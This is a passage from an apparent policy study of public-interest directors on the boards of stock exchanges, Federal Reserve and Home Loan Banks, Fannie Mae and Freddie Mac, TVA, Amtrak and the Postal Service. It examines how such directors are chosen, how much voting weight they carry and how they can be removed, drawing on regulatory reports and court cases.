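India's rules avoid two weaknesses of the American ones. Since 2012 "public interest director" has been a legal category for stock exchanges, defined by a purpose as well as an absence of ties. Such a director must represent the interests of investors, be independent, and have no association that the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the national regulator, considers in conflict with the role. The exchange's board proposes candidates and SEBI chooses, without a shareholder vote. There must be at least as many public interest directors as directors who represent shareholders, and a public interest director chairs the board.

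The National Stock Exchange, India's largest, had a board of this kind when Chitra Ramkrishna became its chief executive in 2013. That year she appointed Anand Subramanian as an adviser, largely on her own authority. He had little relevant experience, and his pay rose from about 1.5 million rupees a year in his previous job to 16.8 million, and then to more than 40 million for part-time work. Ramkrishna also emailed the exchange's confidential information, including financial projections and board agendas, to an unidentified person she described as a spiritual guide living in the Himalayas.

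SEBI's order of February 11, 2022 found that by October 2016 the directors knew of serious irregularities in Subramanian's appointment and pay. The exchange parted ways with him, but the directors left their discussion out of the minutes, saying the matter was confidential and sensitive. That December they let Ramkrishna resign and recorded their appreciation of her work. The order also found that the board had known about the emails and chosen not to tell SEBI. SEBI fined Ramkrishna 30 million rupees and the exchange 20 million, but did not fine any public interest director. It also barred the exchange from launching new products for six months.

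The first failure was one of access, since for three years the board did not see, or did not pursue, what its chief executive was doing. Once the board learned the facts, it lacked the will to report them. SEBI had chosen the public-interest directors to represent investors and expected them to report serious conflicts of interest to it. One or two of them may have argued for doing so, but outsiders cannot tell because the board left the discussion out of its minutes.

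One scandal is weak evidence about public interest directors in general, because directors who quietly stopped something similar at another exchange would not have made the news. Still, the case counts against the hope that defining "public interest director" more carefully will improve how these directors perform. It suggests looking at what happens to directors who stay silent, and at who decides whether they keep their seats.

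In 2023 SEBI amended its rules to require exchange boards to include expertise in areas such as technology, law and risk management, and to count the chief executive as a non-independent director. Public interest directors must at least equal the non-independent directors in number. In late 2024 SEBI considered letting shareholders vote on public interest directors, as they do on the independent directors of ordinary listed companies, but in March 2025 it decided to keep the choice for itself. It also decided that if an exchange's board does not want to reappoint a public interest director after a first term, the board must record its reasons and send them to SEBI. This makes it harder for a board to remove a troublesome director quietly.

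## Who chooses: public seats at Federal Reserve Banks and Home Loan Banks

In the United States, the twelve Federal Reserve Banks and eleven Federal Home Loan Banks use something close to the shareholder vote that SEBI rejected. The private financial firms that own these banks elect some of the directors who are supposed to represent the public. Each Reserve Bank's board also has public directors chosen in Washington, which makes it a good place to look for differences between the two kinds of director.

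### Classes A, B and C

The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, has a Board of Governors in Washington, whose members the President appoints, and twelve regional Reserve Banks. Each Reserve Bank is a corporation, and its member commercial banks hold its stock and vote for six of its nine directors. The banks cannot sell the stock.

| Class (three directors each) | Who chooses them | Whom they represent | Ties to banks |
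|---|---|---|---|
| A | Member banks | Member banks | Allowed, and most work for one |
| B | Member banks | The public | May not be a bank's officer, director or employee |
| C | Board of Governors | The public | Same as Class B, and may not own bank stock |

Small, medium and large member banks vote separately, and each group elects one Class A and one Class B director. The law requires "due but not exclusive consideration" of agriculture, commerce, industry, services, labor and consumers in filling the public seats. The Board of Governors picks each Reserve Bank's chair from Class C and can remove a director of any class. If a President could dismiss governors at will, the President would therefore gain some indirect influence over these boards.

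The directors approve the Reserve Bank's budget, oversee its audits and recommend the interest rate at which it lends to banks, though the Board of Governors makes the final decision on the rate. They also choose the Reserve Bank's president, with the governors' approval. Choosing the president is probably their most important power, because the presidents help set the country's main interest rate. The New York president always has a vote on it, and the other eleven share four votes in rotation.

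Reserve Bank staff also examine banks on the governors' behalf. According to the Chicago Fed's *Director Classes*, the governors' policy excludes all directors from supervisory matters and forbids Reserve Banks to give them confidential supervisory information. But the examiners report through the Reserve Bank's president, so Class A directors used to help choose the person in charge of examining their own banks. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ended this by leaving the choice to Classes B and C. Member banks now elect three of the six directors who choose the president, compared with six of nine before the act.

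### The 2011 review

The same act required the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, to review how the Reserve Banks were governed. For *Federal Reserve Bank Governance* (2011), GAO read three years of minutes from all twelve boards and interviewed at least one director of each class at every bank. It also surveyed the 105 directors who had served for all of 2010, and 91 replied.

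Of the 202 people who served as Federal Reserve Bank directors between 2006 and 2010, six represented labor and five represented consumers. In 2010, 82 of the 108 directors were the president or chief executive of their organization. At least 56 of the 91 who answered the survey had worked in finance. Since there are only 36 Class A seats, at least 20 of those 56 must have held public seats.

Reserve Bank officials told the GAO that labor and consumer leaders were hard to recruit because many were politically active, and the Board of Governors' policy restricts directors' political activity. The pay of $2,000 to $5,000 a year, plus a daily fee of $100 to $300, may also have made recruitment harder.

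The Class B directors elected by the banks were at least as diverse in gender and race as the Class C directors appointed by the governors. Each class had 64 directors over the five years, including 16 women. Fourteen Class B directors belonged to racial or ethnic minorities, compared with nine in Class C.

One likely reason is that the same people found the candidates for both classes. A Reserve Bank typically identified and vetted Class B candidates, and the member banks then elected them, often on a low turnout. For Class C, the Reserve Bank sent the governors at least two names for each vacancy, and the governors usually chose one of them. Some people have moved from one class to the other. Denis Hughes, the president of New York State's main union federation, joined the New York board in Class B in 2004 and switched to Class C in 2006, according to the New York Fed. The GAO doubted that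 having the governors appoint Class B directors would change much, since Reserve Bank officials would still do most of the searching for candidates.

The survey also asked directors whom they primarily represented. Fifty-six said they represented the public and 23 said the banks in their district, which is roughly what one would expect from the law. But the GAO did not publish the answers by class, so they don't show whether Class B directors felt more attached to the banks than Class C directors did.

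None of the 91 said they had helped make a decision about a particular bank under supervision. Two had received supervisory information about particular banks, and 21 had been involved in decisions about pay or promotion in the supervision department. People have reason not to admit a conflict of interest in a survey, but the minutes also showed little contact between directors and supervisors.

Directors mostly contributed news of the local economy, which 89 of the 91 had collected from business and community leaders. Williams (2026), in *House Republicans rally around regional Fed banks*, reports that lawmakers of both parties cited this local knowledge in arguing against merging Reserve Banks. A board of mostly chief executives can supply plenty of such knowledge, but will tend to hear less from borrowers and employees.

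The GAO's count stops at 2010, and evidence about later directors is less complete. The governors appointed David White as a Class C director in San Francisco when he led the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. By 2023 he had left the union and become a partner at a venture capital firm, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Membership Announcements*. Nothing suggests that the move affected his work as a director, but it is unclear whether he should still be counted as a labor representative. In September 2026, *Fed to address conflicts of interest for reserve bank officials* (Campbell 2026) reported that the Fed's inspector general had found inconsistencies in how Reserve Banks search for directors and check candidates' stock holdings.

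### A Goldman Sachs director in a Class C seat

Class C directors face the strictest rules, and the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors appoints them. Neither protection worked well in New York in 2008. That January the governors appointed Stephen Friedman to a Class C seat and made him chair. He was a former chairman of Goldman Sachs, still sat on its board and owned a large amount of its stock. The governors knew this, and the rules allowed it because Goldman was then an investment bank that the Fed did not supervise.

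On September 21, at the height of the financial crisis, Goldman became a bank holding company, which put it under the Fed's supervision and made Friedman ineligible for his seat. Without consulting its full board, the New York Fed asked the governors to waive the rule. The board already had one vacancy, and the bank soon also needed Friedman to lead the search for a new president, because Timothy Geithner was leaving to run the Treasury.

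The governors did not grant the waiver until January 21, 2009. Friedman bought 37,300 more Goldman shares while he waited and another 15,300 the day after the waiver was granted. The GAO attributed the purchases made during the wait to an automatic plan, whereas Friedman told Congress that Goldman's lawyers had approved both trades beforehand. The search he led ended with the selection of William Dudley, a New York Fed official who had been Goldman's chief U.S. economist. Irwin's *New York Fed Chairman Stephen Friedman resigns* recounts that Friedman resigned on May 7, after the press reported the share purchases, and called his continued presence a "distraction." Hughes, the union leader, took over as chair.

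Critics were particularly suspicious about AIG, an insurance company the Fed had rescued. In November 2008 the New York Fed arranged for AIG's trading partners, including Goldman, to be paid in full. Friedman denied any part in the decision in *Prepared Testimony of Stephen Friedman* (2010). He said he had heard about the deal by telephone the evening before it was announced, when it had already been signed. He also said that a Reserve Bank's board was in many respects closer to an "Advisory Board" than to a company's board.

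The GAO's findings support him on the main point. At least 18 current or former directors had ties to firms that borrowed from the Fed's emergency programs, but the GAO found no evidence that the boards had approved borrowers or set terms, or that these firms got better treatment. Fifteen of the 18 were Class A directors, two were Class B and one was Class C.

Friedman's defense, however, is a problem for supporters of public seats. If he is right, the chair of the New York board, a public director, learned of one of the most disputed uses of public money in the crisis only when it was too late to object. Keeping directors out of supervision and rescues protected the public from his conflict of interest, but it would also have kept out a director with no conflict.

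If a director unexpectedly becomes ineligible, the governors now allow 60 days to sell the holdings or resign, and the director must step back from their duties in the meantime. Waivers remain possible in rare and urgent cases.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, joined the San Francisco Fed's board in 2019 as a Class A director. The San Francisco Fed also supervised his bank. Derby (2023) reported in *CEO of failed Silicon Valley Bank no longer a director* that Becker left the board on March 10, 2023, the day the bank failed, and that a Fed spokesperson would not explain how he left.

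Officials had considered removing Becker from the San Francisco Fed's board in 2022, when examiners were about to lower Silicon Valley Bank's rating. According to American Banker's *SF Fed wanted to boot SVB's Becker from board before failure*, they decided that forcing him out would signal to the market that SVB was in trouble and so might illegally disclose confidential information. The Fed's inspector general found that Becker's service created the appearance of a conflict of interest but not an actual one, and suggested that banks nominate retired executives instead.

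The New York Fed had faced the same problem in 2008 with a public director. Richard Fuld, the chief executive of the investment bank Lehman Brothers, held a Class B seat. As Lehman weakened, officials worried that the firm would collapse sooner if he publicly resigned from the Fed's board. He resigned shortly before Lehman went bankrupt. Although Fuld represented the public and Becker the banks, both were running financial firms that the Fed could not publicly question.

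Some politicians suspected that Becker's seat had led supervisors to treat his bank gently. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) gives more ordinary explanations for the weak supervision. The bank had about three dedicated examiners while it was growing fastest, and their work followed a planning model designed for small banks. Between 2019 and 2020, its assets rose from almost $70 billion to more than $100 billion, but the hours examiners spent on it fell from 7,919 to 6,872.

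Public directors held six of the nine San Francisco seats. None of them was supposed to see the bank's ratings, so they could hardly have pressed for tougher supervision of it. In October 2026 the Fed announced that it would regroup supervision into five regions, each under one leader (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). That could weaken the link between the examiners and the presidents whom Reserve Bank directors choose.

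### The Home Loan Banks

The Federal Home Loan Banks lend at low rates to the members that own them, mostly banks, credit unions and insurers, to support housing and community lending. Until 2008 their regulator appointed a minority of each board's directors, including at least two from organizations that represented consumers or communities. The housing act of that year ended these appointments, along with presidential appointments at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and created a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). The members could already elect directors from among their own officers and directors, and the act let them elect all the others, now called independent directors (FHFA, *Federal Home Loan Bank Boards of Directors*, 2009).

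Under the U.S. Code's *Directors* section, a Home Loan Bank's standard board has 13 members. Directors from member firms must be a majority and independent directors at least two-fifths, so the only possible split is seven member directors and six independent directors. At least two of the six must be public interest directors, with more than four years' experience representing consumer or community interests in banking services, credit needs, housing or financial consumer protection. No independent director may work for a member firm or sit on its board.

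This definition is better than most stock exchanges' definitions because it covers what candidates have done for the public as well as whom they have worked for. Helen Marsh, the hypothetical professor who passed several exchanges' tests despite her consulting fees, would not qualify without a record of advocacy or similar work. But two of 13 seats is a much smaller share than the public's six of nine at a Reserve Bank.

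The Bank's existing board, on which members have the majority, nominates the candidates after consulting an advisory council drawn partly from housing and community groups. The members then vote. If there is only one candidate for each seat, a candidate needs just 20 percent of eligible votes. As at the Reserve Banks, the real choice is probably made before the election, but here it is made by a board that answers to the members.

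In 2024 FHFA proposed new rules on directors' qualifications, elections, removal and conflicts of interest. The proposal called for a conflict-of-interest policy "consistent with the public interest." In CFHLB (2025), the Banks' trade council objected that the phrase was too broad and vague, and asked FHFA to delete it or tie it to the mission in the Banks' founding act. Comments closed in February 2025, and FR Tracker (2024), a site that follows federal rules, lists no effective date for the proposal.

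### Election and behavior

There is good theoretical reason to expect elected public directors to go easier on the firms that elect them. The reason is stronger at the Home Loan Banks, where members' money is directly at stake. Each Bank must spend at least 10 percent of its earnings on affordable housing, and its directors can choose to spend more. The Bank could otherwise use that extra money for dividends or cheaper loans to its members. A public interest director who pushes for more housing spending will later need those members' votes to stay on the board.

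There is little evidence that this happens. The GAO's figures show that Class B and Class C directors at the Reserve Banks had similar backgrounds, but they don't show how either class voted. The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because Reserve Bank staff recruited both classes and term limits give directors in their second term little reason to seek anyone's favor. Even if election by the banks has a strong effect, it may be hard to detect on these boards.

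The Home Loan Banks should offer a better test, since the power to fill the same seats passed from the regulator to the members in 2008. A researcher could compare how much each Bank chose to spend on housing before and after the change. But the change came during a housing crash, which would have affected that spending regardless of who chose the directors.

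## How many votes: presidential appointees at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Until 2008 the President could appoint five of the eighteen directors at each of two large mortgage companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and shareholders elected the other thirteen. Unlike public interest directors at the Home Loan Banks today, the appointees did not need the votes of the firms they were watching. But they were too few to pass anything by themselves, and both companies had major accounting scandals while presidential appointees sat on their boards.

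### Private companies with a public mission

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from banks and other lenders but don't lend to home buyers themselves. Their purchases give lenders money for new loans. They keep some of these mortgages as investments and turn others into securities, which they sell to investors with a guarantee against borrowers' defaults. Congress set up Fannie Mae as a government agency in 1938 and moved it into private ownership in 1968. It chartered Freddie Mac in 1970 to stabilize mortgage markets and widen access to housing, according to the Corporate Research Project's *The Scandal in Home Mortgage Financing*. Freddie Mac's shareholders elected their first board in 1990.

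Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had privileges that ordinary firms lack, including a line of credit at the Treasury. Investors also assumed that the government would rescue the companies, which could therefore borrow cheaply and borrowed a great deal. Treasury Secretary John Snow, in *Proposals for Housing GSE Reform*, told senators in 2005 that Fannie Mae's mortgage investments had grown from $114 billion in 1990 to $902 billion in 2003, and Freddie Mac's from $22 billion to $660 billion. Both companies had less than half as much capital to absorb losses as financial institutions of similar size.

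The presidential seats gave the government a say in companies that had a public mission and whose losses might fall on taxpayers. The president appointed five of each company's eighteen directors, presumably as a compromise, since a government majority would have made it hard to call the companies private.

### The appointees

The White House's *President Bush to Nominate Two and Appoint Seventeen Individuals* (2002) lists five people for each board and the interest each would represent: real estate, mortgage lending, homebuilding, community interests or the public. Three of the five represented industries that benefit when Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy more mortgages. These three were government-appointed, but they were closer to constituency directors than to public-interest directors. The labels were also loose, since Fannie Mae's mortgage lending representative, William Harvey, was the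 president of Hampton University, though he had served on the boards of several banks.

Many appointees came from politics. President Clinton's choices for Fannie Mae included a former White House counsel, a former mayor of Atlanta and a former congressman. In February 2000, Clinton appointed Rahm Emanuel, his former political director, to Freddie Mac's board. Emanuel stayed for 14 months and earned at least $320,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama aide had stint at Freddie*. The board met no more than six times a year, and Emanuel, unlike most directors, had no committee work.

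Appointees served one-year terms, which the President could renew. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), the companies' regulator at the time, calculated in its *Report of the Special Examination of Freddie Mac* (2003) that Freddie Mac's appointees stayed an average of 14.6 months between 1998 and 2003, long enough for about six regular meetings. Nine of the thirteen elected directors had been on the board since 1990. Fannie Mae's appointees tended to stay longer, and one, José Villarreal, served six years.

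Appointed and elected directors had the same legal duties. Michelle Engler, one of President Bush's appointees at Freddie Mac, told OFHEO's examiners that management treated the two groups alike. But between 1990 and 2003 no presidential appointee there chaired a permanent committee.

### The accounting scandals

Freddie Mac promoted itself to investors as "Steady Freddie." To keep its profits growing smoothly, it used improper reserves and complicated trades to push income into later years. It eventually had to restate its accounts by $5 billion. In June 2003 the board dismissed the three top executives, and the share price fell by almost 20 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Accounting and Management Problems at Freddie Mac*.

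Fannie Mae's regulator, OFHEO, concluded that managers had manipulated the accounts to reach profit targets that determined their bonuses. Its *Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006) estimated that the company had overstated its income and capital by $10.6 billion. Fannie Mae's chief executive, Franklin Raines, received more than $90 million over six years, including over $52 million that depended directly on those targets. OFHEO (2006) announced that Fannie Mae had agreed to pay $400 million in penalties.

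Freddie Mac's directors were warned repeatedly. In June 1999 the chief financial officer told them at least three times that the company was making trades to smooth its income. They also learned that month that the SEC was worried about companies engaging in this practice. In September 2000 the chair of the audit committee told the full board, which then included Emanuel, that there was a "high risk" of having to restate earnings. OFHEO found that the directors approved a plan to fix the problem but accepted progress reports without making sure managers carried it out.

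The directors also saw only what the top executives wanted them to see. The executives held "dry runs" at which they edited other managers' presentations to the board. One director told the examiners that if an outside director phoned an employee, the chief executive would call that director five minutes later. Fannie Mae's managers likewise controlled the board's agenda, papers and minutes, and OFHEO called that board "passive and complacent."

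OFHEO wanted Congress to abolish the presidential seats. It argued that Freddie Mac's appointees left too soon to play a meaningful role, and that the company's elected directors had stayed so long that they had lost their skepticism. It recommended a ten-year limit for the elected directors. Longer terms would have addressed its complaint about the appointees just as directly.

Short terms can't be the whole explanation, though. At least one presidential appointee sat on Fannie Mae's audit committee in every year from 1998 to 2004. The committee failed even though these appointees had better access than Emanuel did and some had several years to learn the business.

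### When five votes matter

Suppose all eighteen directors attend, a motion needs ten votes to pass, and the five appointees vote together. The appointees then decide the result only when five to nine of the other thirteen directors vote yes. With four or fewer of those votes, the motion fails even if the appointees support it, and with ten or more, it passes even if they oppose it.

How often that happens depends on how the thirteen vote. If each tosses a coin, there are 2¹³ = 8,192 equally likely outcomes. Five to nine of them vote yes in 1,287 + 1,716 + 1,716 + 1,287 + 715 = 6,721 of those outcomes, so the appointees decide 82 percent of motions.

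If each of the thirteen backs management's motion with probability 0.9, still independently of the others, the chance of exactly nine yes votes is 715 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1⁴ = 0.0277. The chance of exactly eight is 0.0055, and five, six and seven add 0.0009. The total is about 0.034, so the appointees decide roughly 3 percent of motions.

| Chance that each of the other directors votes yes | Motions decided by a bloc of five | Motions decided by one director voting alone |
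|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 82 percent | 19 percent |
| 90 percent | 3 percent | Less than 0.01 percent |

The bloc has five votes in both rows, but they can affect the outcome only when the other directors are divided. The appointees need at least four of the other thirteen directors to vote with them to defeat a management proposal, and five to pass their own. A lone public director can decide a vote only if the other seventeen split nine to eight, which almost never happens on a board that usually agrees with its managers.

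Even 3 percent may be too high for Freddie Mac. The calculation assumes that directors decide separately, but directors who all follow the chief executive will never split their votes. Notes from a December 2000 committee meeting record why two long-serving directors approved a plan for the company's performance targets: "if LB happy, we're happy." LB was Leland Brendsel, the chief executive. The appointees also might not have voted together, since a homebuilders' representative and a community representative could easily want different things.

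But the motions that divide boards may be the ones that matter most. A bloc that decides 3 percent of votes could still be valuable if those votes include a disputed merger or the dismissal of a chief executive.

### Using a seat without winning votes

A director in the minority can still ask for papers. Under Delaware law, which Fannie Mae had chosen for its corporate governance, directors may inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their job, and can go to court if managers refuse. This right is particularly useful when executives edit what the board sees, but the director has to know roughly what to ask for.

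Dissenting directors can have their objections recorded in the minutes. For some decisions, such as an unlawful dividend, this protects them from personal liability. A recorded objection also makes it harder for colleagues to say later that nobody warned them, so they may be more careful before they vote.

Delay is a weaker tool. A Delaware board can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing, so one refusal forces a meeting, where the dissenter can ask for more time or an outside opinion. The majority can refuse and vote that afternoon, but it may wait a week if the request is reasonable and will appear in the minutes.

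Finally, a director can resign publicly. Under current SEC rules, if a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about how the company is run, the company must disclose this within four business days and publish any letter the director has written about it. Such a disclosure could be very damaging to a company that depends on investors' confidence. Threatening to resign is often more effective than resigning, because a director can resign only once and then loses access to the company's information.

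Fannie Mae's appointees had good opportunities to use these tools in 2003. That July, lawyers hired by Freddie Mac's board published their findings on that company's accounts. Fannie Mae's board met nine more times that year, but the minutes record no further discussion of whether Fannie Mae had similar problems. In October the lawyer for Roger Barnes, an employee who had alleged that managers were manipulating earnings, threatened to sue, but the board did not order an independent investigation. In January 2004 the audit committee reported that staff had identified 31 accounting issues at Freddie Mac, of which the committee had reviewed four in detail.

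One director could have asked for a written analysis of the other 27 and put the request on record without a vote. Two of the President's appointees, Harvey and a lawyer named Taylor Segue, were on the audit committee. They may have asked questions that management, which controlled the minutes, left out. But OFHEO describes a board that kept relying on managers' assurances, and if any appointee objected strongly, it made no visible difference.

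### Patronage or poor design

Emanuel's pay and light duties support the view that the seats were patronage, which let a President reward allies with well-paid jobs that required little work. Appointing political figures may also have suited the companies, which needed support in Washington. On this view, abolishing the seats did the public no harm.

A defender of public directors could reply that Congress never gave these seats a fair chance. The appointees lacked three things that Christopher Stone's plan had included: a secure term, their own staff and functions beyond those of the elected directors. Most of the President's appointees also represented people who wanted more mortgage lending, so they had little reason to question a company that said its own growth was good for housing.

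The defender is right about the design, but the scandals do not show that a better design would have worked, and they give some reason to doubt it. Freddie Mac's elected directors had years of experience and chaired all the permanent committees, yet they did no better than the appointees. The directors' main failure was to accept what managers told them, so staff who could examine the accounts independently might have helped more than longer terms.

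### The end of the seats

The Bush administration turned against the seats before OFHEO's Freddie Mac report came out. Snow suggested abolishing them in September 2003, as the Herald-Standard's *Treasury asks government to take stronger hand* reported. The next month, Snow (2003) argued for this in *Proposals for Improving the Regulation of the Housing GSEs* on the grounds that directors should serve shareholders and be accountable to them, and that "One man cannot serve two masters." The appointees already had the same legal duties as the elected directors, so his objection has more force as a description of how people behave when one party appoints them and they are legally required to serve another.

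The President could leave the seats empty without waiting for Congress. Bush's appointees at Fannie Mae left in 2004, and by 2007 the presidential seats at both companies were vacant because the administration opposed filling them, Inman (2007) reported. The administration had also blocked public interest directors at the Home Loan Banks while pressing Congress for stronger supervision, according to National Mortgage News' *FHLBank public interest directors extended*. The vacancies may therefore have been partly a bargaining tactic. A bill that passed the House in 2007 would have cut each board to 13 directors and ended the appointments. Attempts to keep three or five presidential seats failed. The housing act of July 2008 abolished the presidential seats and left shareholders to elect the whole board.

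That arrangement lasted less than six weeks. As mortgage losses mounted in September 2008, the new regulator, FHFA, put both companies into conservatorship, which gave it the powers of their shareholders, directors and officers. FHFA now chooses the directors, who owe their duties to it alone. It can also overrule a unanimous board, so the government is no longer limited by having a minority of the votes.

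In March 2025 FHFA's new director, William Pulte, removed 14 directors from the two boards and made himself chair of both. By the following month he also chaired Freddie Mac's executive and nominating committees (Freddie Mac, 2025). In June 2026 Volkova (2026), in *Pulte's new intelligence role clouds FHFA agenda*, reported that he had also become acting director of national intelligence and that people in the mortgage industry thought this could delay a sale of the companies' shares. By November the effort to release the companies from government control had failed, according to Pascus (2026), in *How the push to privatization fell apart*.

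The government can now get any decision it wants from either board, something the five presidential appointees could never do. But since Pulte's takeover, the regulator has chaired the boards he regulates, and he can remove any director who challenges him.

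## Who can remove a director: TVA, Amtrak and the Postal Service

Directors have good reason to avoid displeasing anyone who can remove them. American public bodies usually address this with for-cause protection, a rule that an office-holder can be removed only for stated faults such as neglect or misconduct. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress cannot give this protection to the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. The boards of three government businesses show what the ruling could mean for public directors: the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which supplies electricity to about 10 million people in seven southeastern states; Amtrak, which runs long-distance passenger trains; and the Postal Service.

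| | TVA | Amtrak | Postal Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | Nine | Ten | Eleven |
| Who chooses them | The President, with the Senate's consent | The same for eight; the Secretary of Transportation and Amtrak's chief executive also sit | The same for nine "governors," who choose the Postmaster General and help choose a deputy |
| Term of appointees | Five years | Five years | Seven years |
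| Party limit | None | At most five of the eight from one party | At most five of the nine from one party |
| What the statute provides on removal by the President | Required if a director plays politics in hiring; otherwise silent | Silent | Governors only for cause |

The U.S. Code's *Membership, operation, and duties of the Board of Directors* (2007) requires at least seven of TVA's directors to live in the area it serves. The Postal Service's governors come closest to being public-interest directors, because by law they represent "the public interest generally" and may not represent a particular group of mail users.

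### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Congress created TVA in 1933 to build dams, control floods and sell cheap power. It originally had three directors with nine-year terms. The U.S. Code's *Directors of the Authority* (2003) still described this arrangement. The first chairman, Arthur Morgan, an engineer, fell out with the other two directors, largely over how far to cooperate with private power companies, and publicly accused them of dishonesty. In March 1938 President Roosevelt called all three to the White House and asked Morgan for evidence. Morgan refused to give it to anyone but Congress, and Roosevelt dismissed him.

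Morgan sued, arguing that the statute allowed only two kinds of removal. *Officers and employees; nonpolitical appointment; removal for violation*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the President to remove any director found to have used a political test in hiring or promotion. Congress can also remove a director by a resolution of both houses. In *Morgan v. TVA* (1940), a federal appeals court rejected Morgan's argument. It held that building dams and generating power was executive work, so the President could dismiss the people in charge of it unless Congress had clearly provided otherwise.

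TVA's directors therefore had no legal protection from removal, but for decades they often acted as if they did. Truthdig's *The Nation's Largest Public Utility Is Going Back to Coal* recounts that TVA kept closing coal plants for economic reasons despite pressure from the first Trump administration. Even after President Biden had appointed six of the nine directors, TVA was off track for his goal of carbon-free power by 2035, according to ABC News' *US utility pledges more transparency after lack of notice*. One reason may be that the board had let the chief executive make decisions about power plants. In August 2020, however, Trump fired the chair and another director over a plan to outsource technology jobs, and TVA dropped the plan within days.

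In early 2025 the TVA board had only six members, all chosen by Biden, because the Senate had not acted on three more of his nominees. WUNC's *TVA board lacks quorum after Trump fires 2 board members* (2025) reported that Trump fired two directors within a week, including the chair, after Tennessee's two senators published an article calling for new leadership. That left four directors, one short of a quorum, and Trump later fired a third Biden appointee. Without a quorum, the board could not approve plans for new plants, although a senator at the hearing on Trump's nominees said TVA might need 30 to 80 percent more generating capacity within a decade (Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, 2025).

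The Senate confirmed four new directors on December 18, 2025, bringing the board to seven, according to T&D World's *TVA Appoints Four New Members to its Board of Directors* (2026). On February 11, 2026, the board held its first meeting with a quorum in nearly a year. It voted unanimously to keep running two large coal plants that TVA had planned to close by 2027 and 2028, according to Utility Dive. TVA (2026) described the decision as "aligning with the Administration's energy dominance strategy." The directors also removed renewable energy and diversity policies from TVA's strategic plan, the public radio station WUOT (2026) reported, and let Elon Musk's company xAI double the power it draws.

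The vote was unanimous, so none of the three remaining Biden appointees opposed keeping the coal plants. They may have feared that they would be removed next, or thought that TVA needed every plant it had when demand was growing so fast. Either way, in less than a year the President turned a board that had ignored his predecessor's main energy goal into one that thanked him for his policies.

Nominees also have reason to please senators. Bose (2026) reported on October 30, in *Blackburn Took Campaign Gifts From TVA Board Nominees While Backing Their Candidacies*, that four of Trump's nominees had given campaign money to Marsha Blackburn, one of Tennessee's senators, and to other Republicans while the Senate was considering their nominations. People often give to politicians they already like, so the gifts need not have been an attempt to win the seats, but they give TVA's customers reason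 to wonder how independent these directors will be of the politicians who helped them.

### Amtrak

Congress created Amtrak in 1970 as a for-profit corporation and declared that it was not a government agency. The Supreme Court has twice treated it as a government entity for constitutional purposes despite that declaration.

The first case began when an artist, Michael Lebron, rented a billboard in New York's Penn Station for a work attacking the Coors family's support for right-wing causes. Amtrak refused to display it because it was political. The First Amendment restrains only the government, so Lebron had to show that Amtrak was part of it. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court agreed with him by eight votes to one. It held that a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government creates it by a special law,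 for public ends, and keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors. Fannie Mae and Comsat would not have met this test, because the President appointed only a minority of their directors.

The second case concerned a 2008 law that told Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write standards for passenger trains together, including for punctuality. Freight railroads own most of the track Amtrak uses, and they could face an investigation if its trains ran late. They complained that Congress had given regulatory power to a private company. In *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015), the Court held that Amtrak was governmental for this purpose too. Its reasons included the political branches' control of Amtrak's board, goals and budget, and it noted the executive branch's view that the President could remove the appointed directors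 without cause. The railroads later won in the appeals court on a different argument, that it was unfair to let Amtrak help regulate its competitors.

A President may not need to dismiss anyone to change a company's leadership. Amtrak's board was supposed to decide who served as chief executive, but Stephen Gardner resigned from that job in March 2025, saying that he wanted the company to keep the administration's full confidence.

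### The Postal Service

Until 1970 the Postmaster General sat in the President's cabinet, and post office jobs were a reward for party supporters. Congress then gave the governors the power to appoint and dismiss the Postmaster General and to set the salary. A President who wants to replace the Postmaster General has to persuade the governors or wait for their terms to end.

The governors' for-cause protection has restrained a President at least once. In the winter of 1992–93, President George H. W. Bush told the governors to withdraw from a lawsuit over postal rates and threatened to remove those who refused. They went to court, and a judge barred him from removing them.

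Louis DeJoy's time as Postmaster General is a better test of how governors behave when they are secure in their posts. The governors chose him in 2020, and Democrats soon accused him of slowing the mail before that year's election. Biden could not dismiss him, and although Biden had appointed five of the nine governors by 2022, DeJoy stayed until March 2025. Some of Biden's governors may have believed in DeJoy's ten-year plan for the service, but they probably would not have kept him so long if Biden had been able to replace them at will.

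### *Trump v. Slaughter* and *Trump v. Cook*

In March 2025 Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office," but Trump told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. A 1935 case about the same commission, *Humphrey's Executor*, directly supported her claim.

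On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice Roberts began with the Constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to one President. He reasoned that officials who use that power act as the President's deputies, so the President must be able to dismiss them or voters would not know whom to blame. He found support in debates of 1789, when Congress set up the first departments and recognized that the President could remove their heads. The FTC clearly used executive power because it wrote binding rules, decided cases against companies and sued on the government's behalf.

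Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution never mentions a general power to remove officials. Congress had protected members of such commissions since 1887, with the agreement of Presidents from both parties. She also warned that other safeguards would lose their force, such as limits on how many commissioners may belong to one party. Such a limit means little if the President can dismiss everyone from the other party, and after the firings the FTC had only Republicans left.

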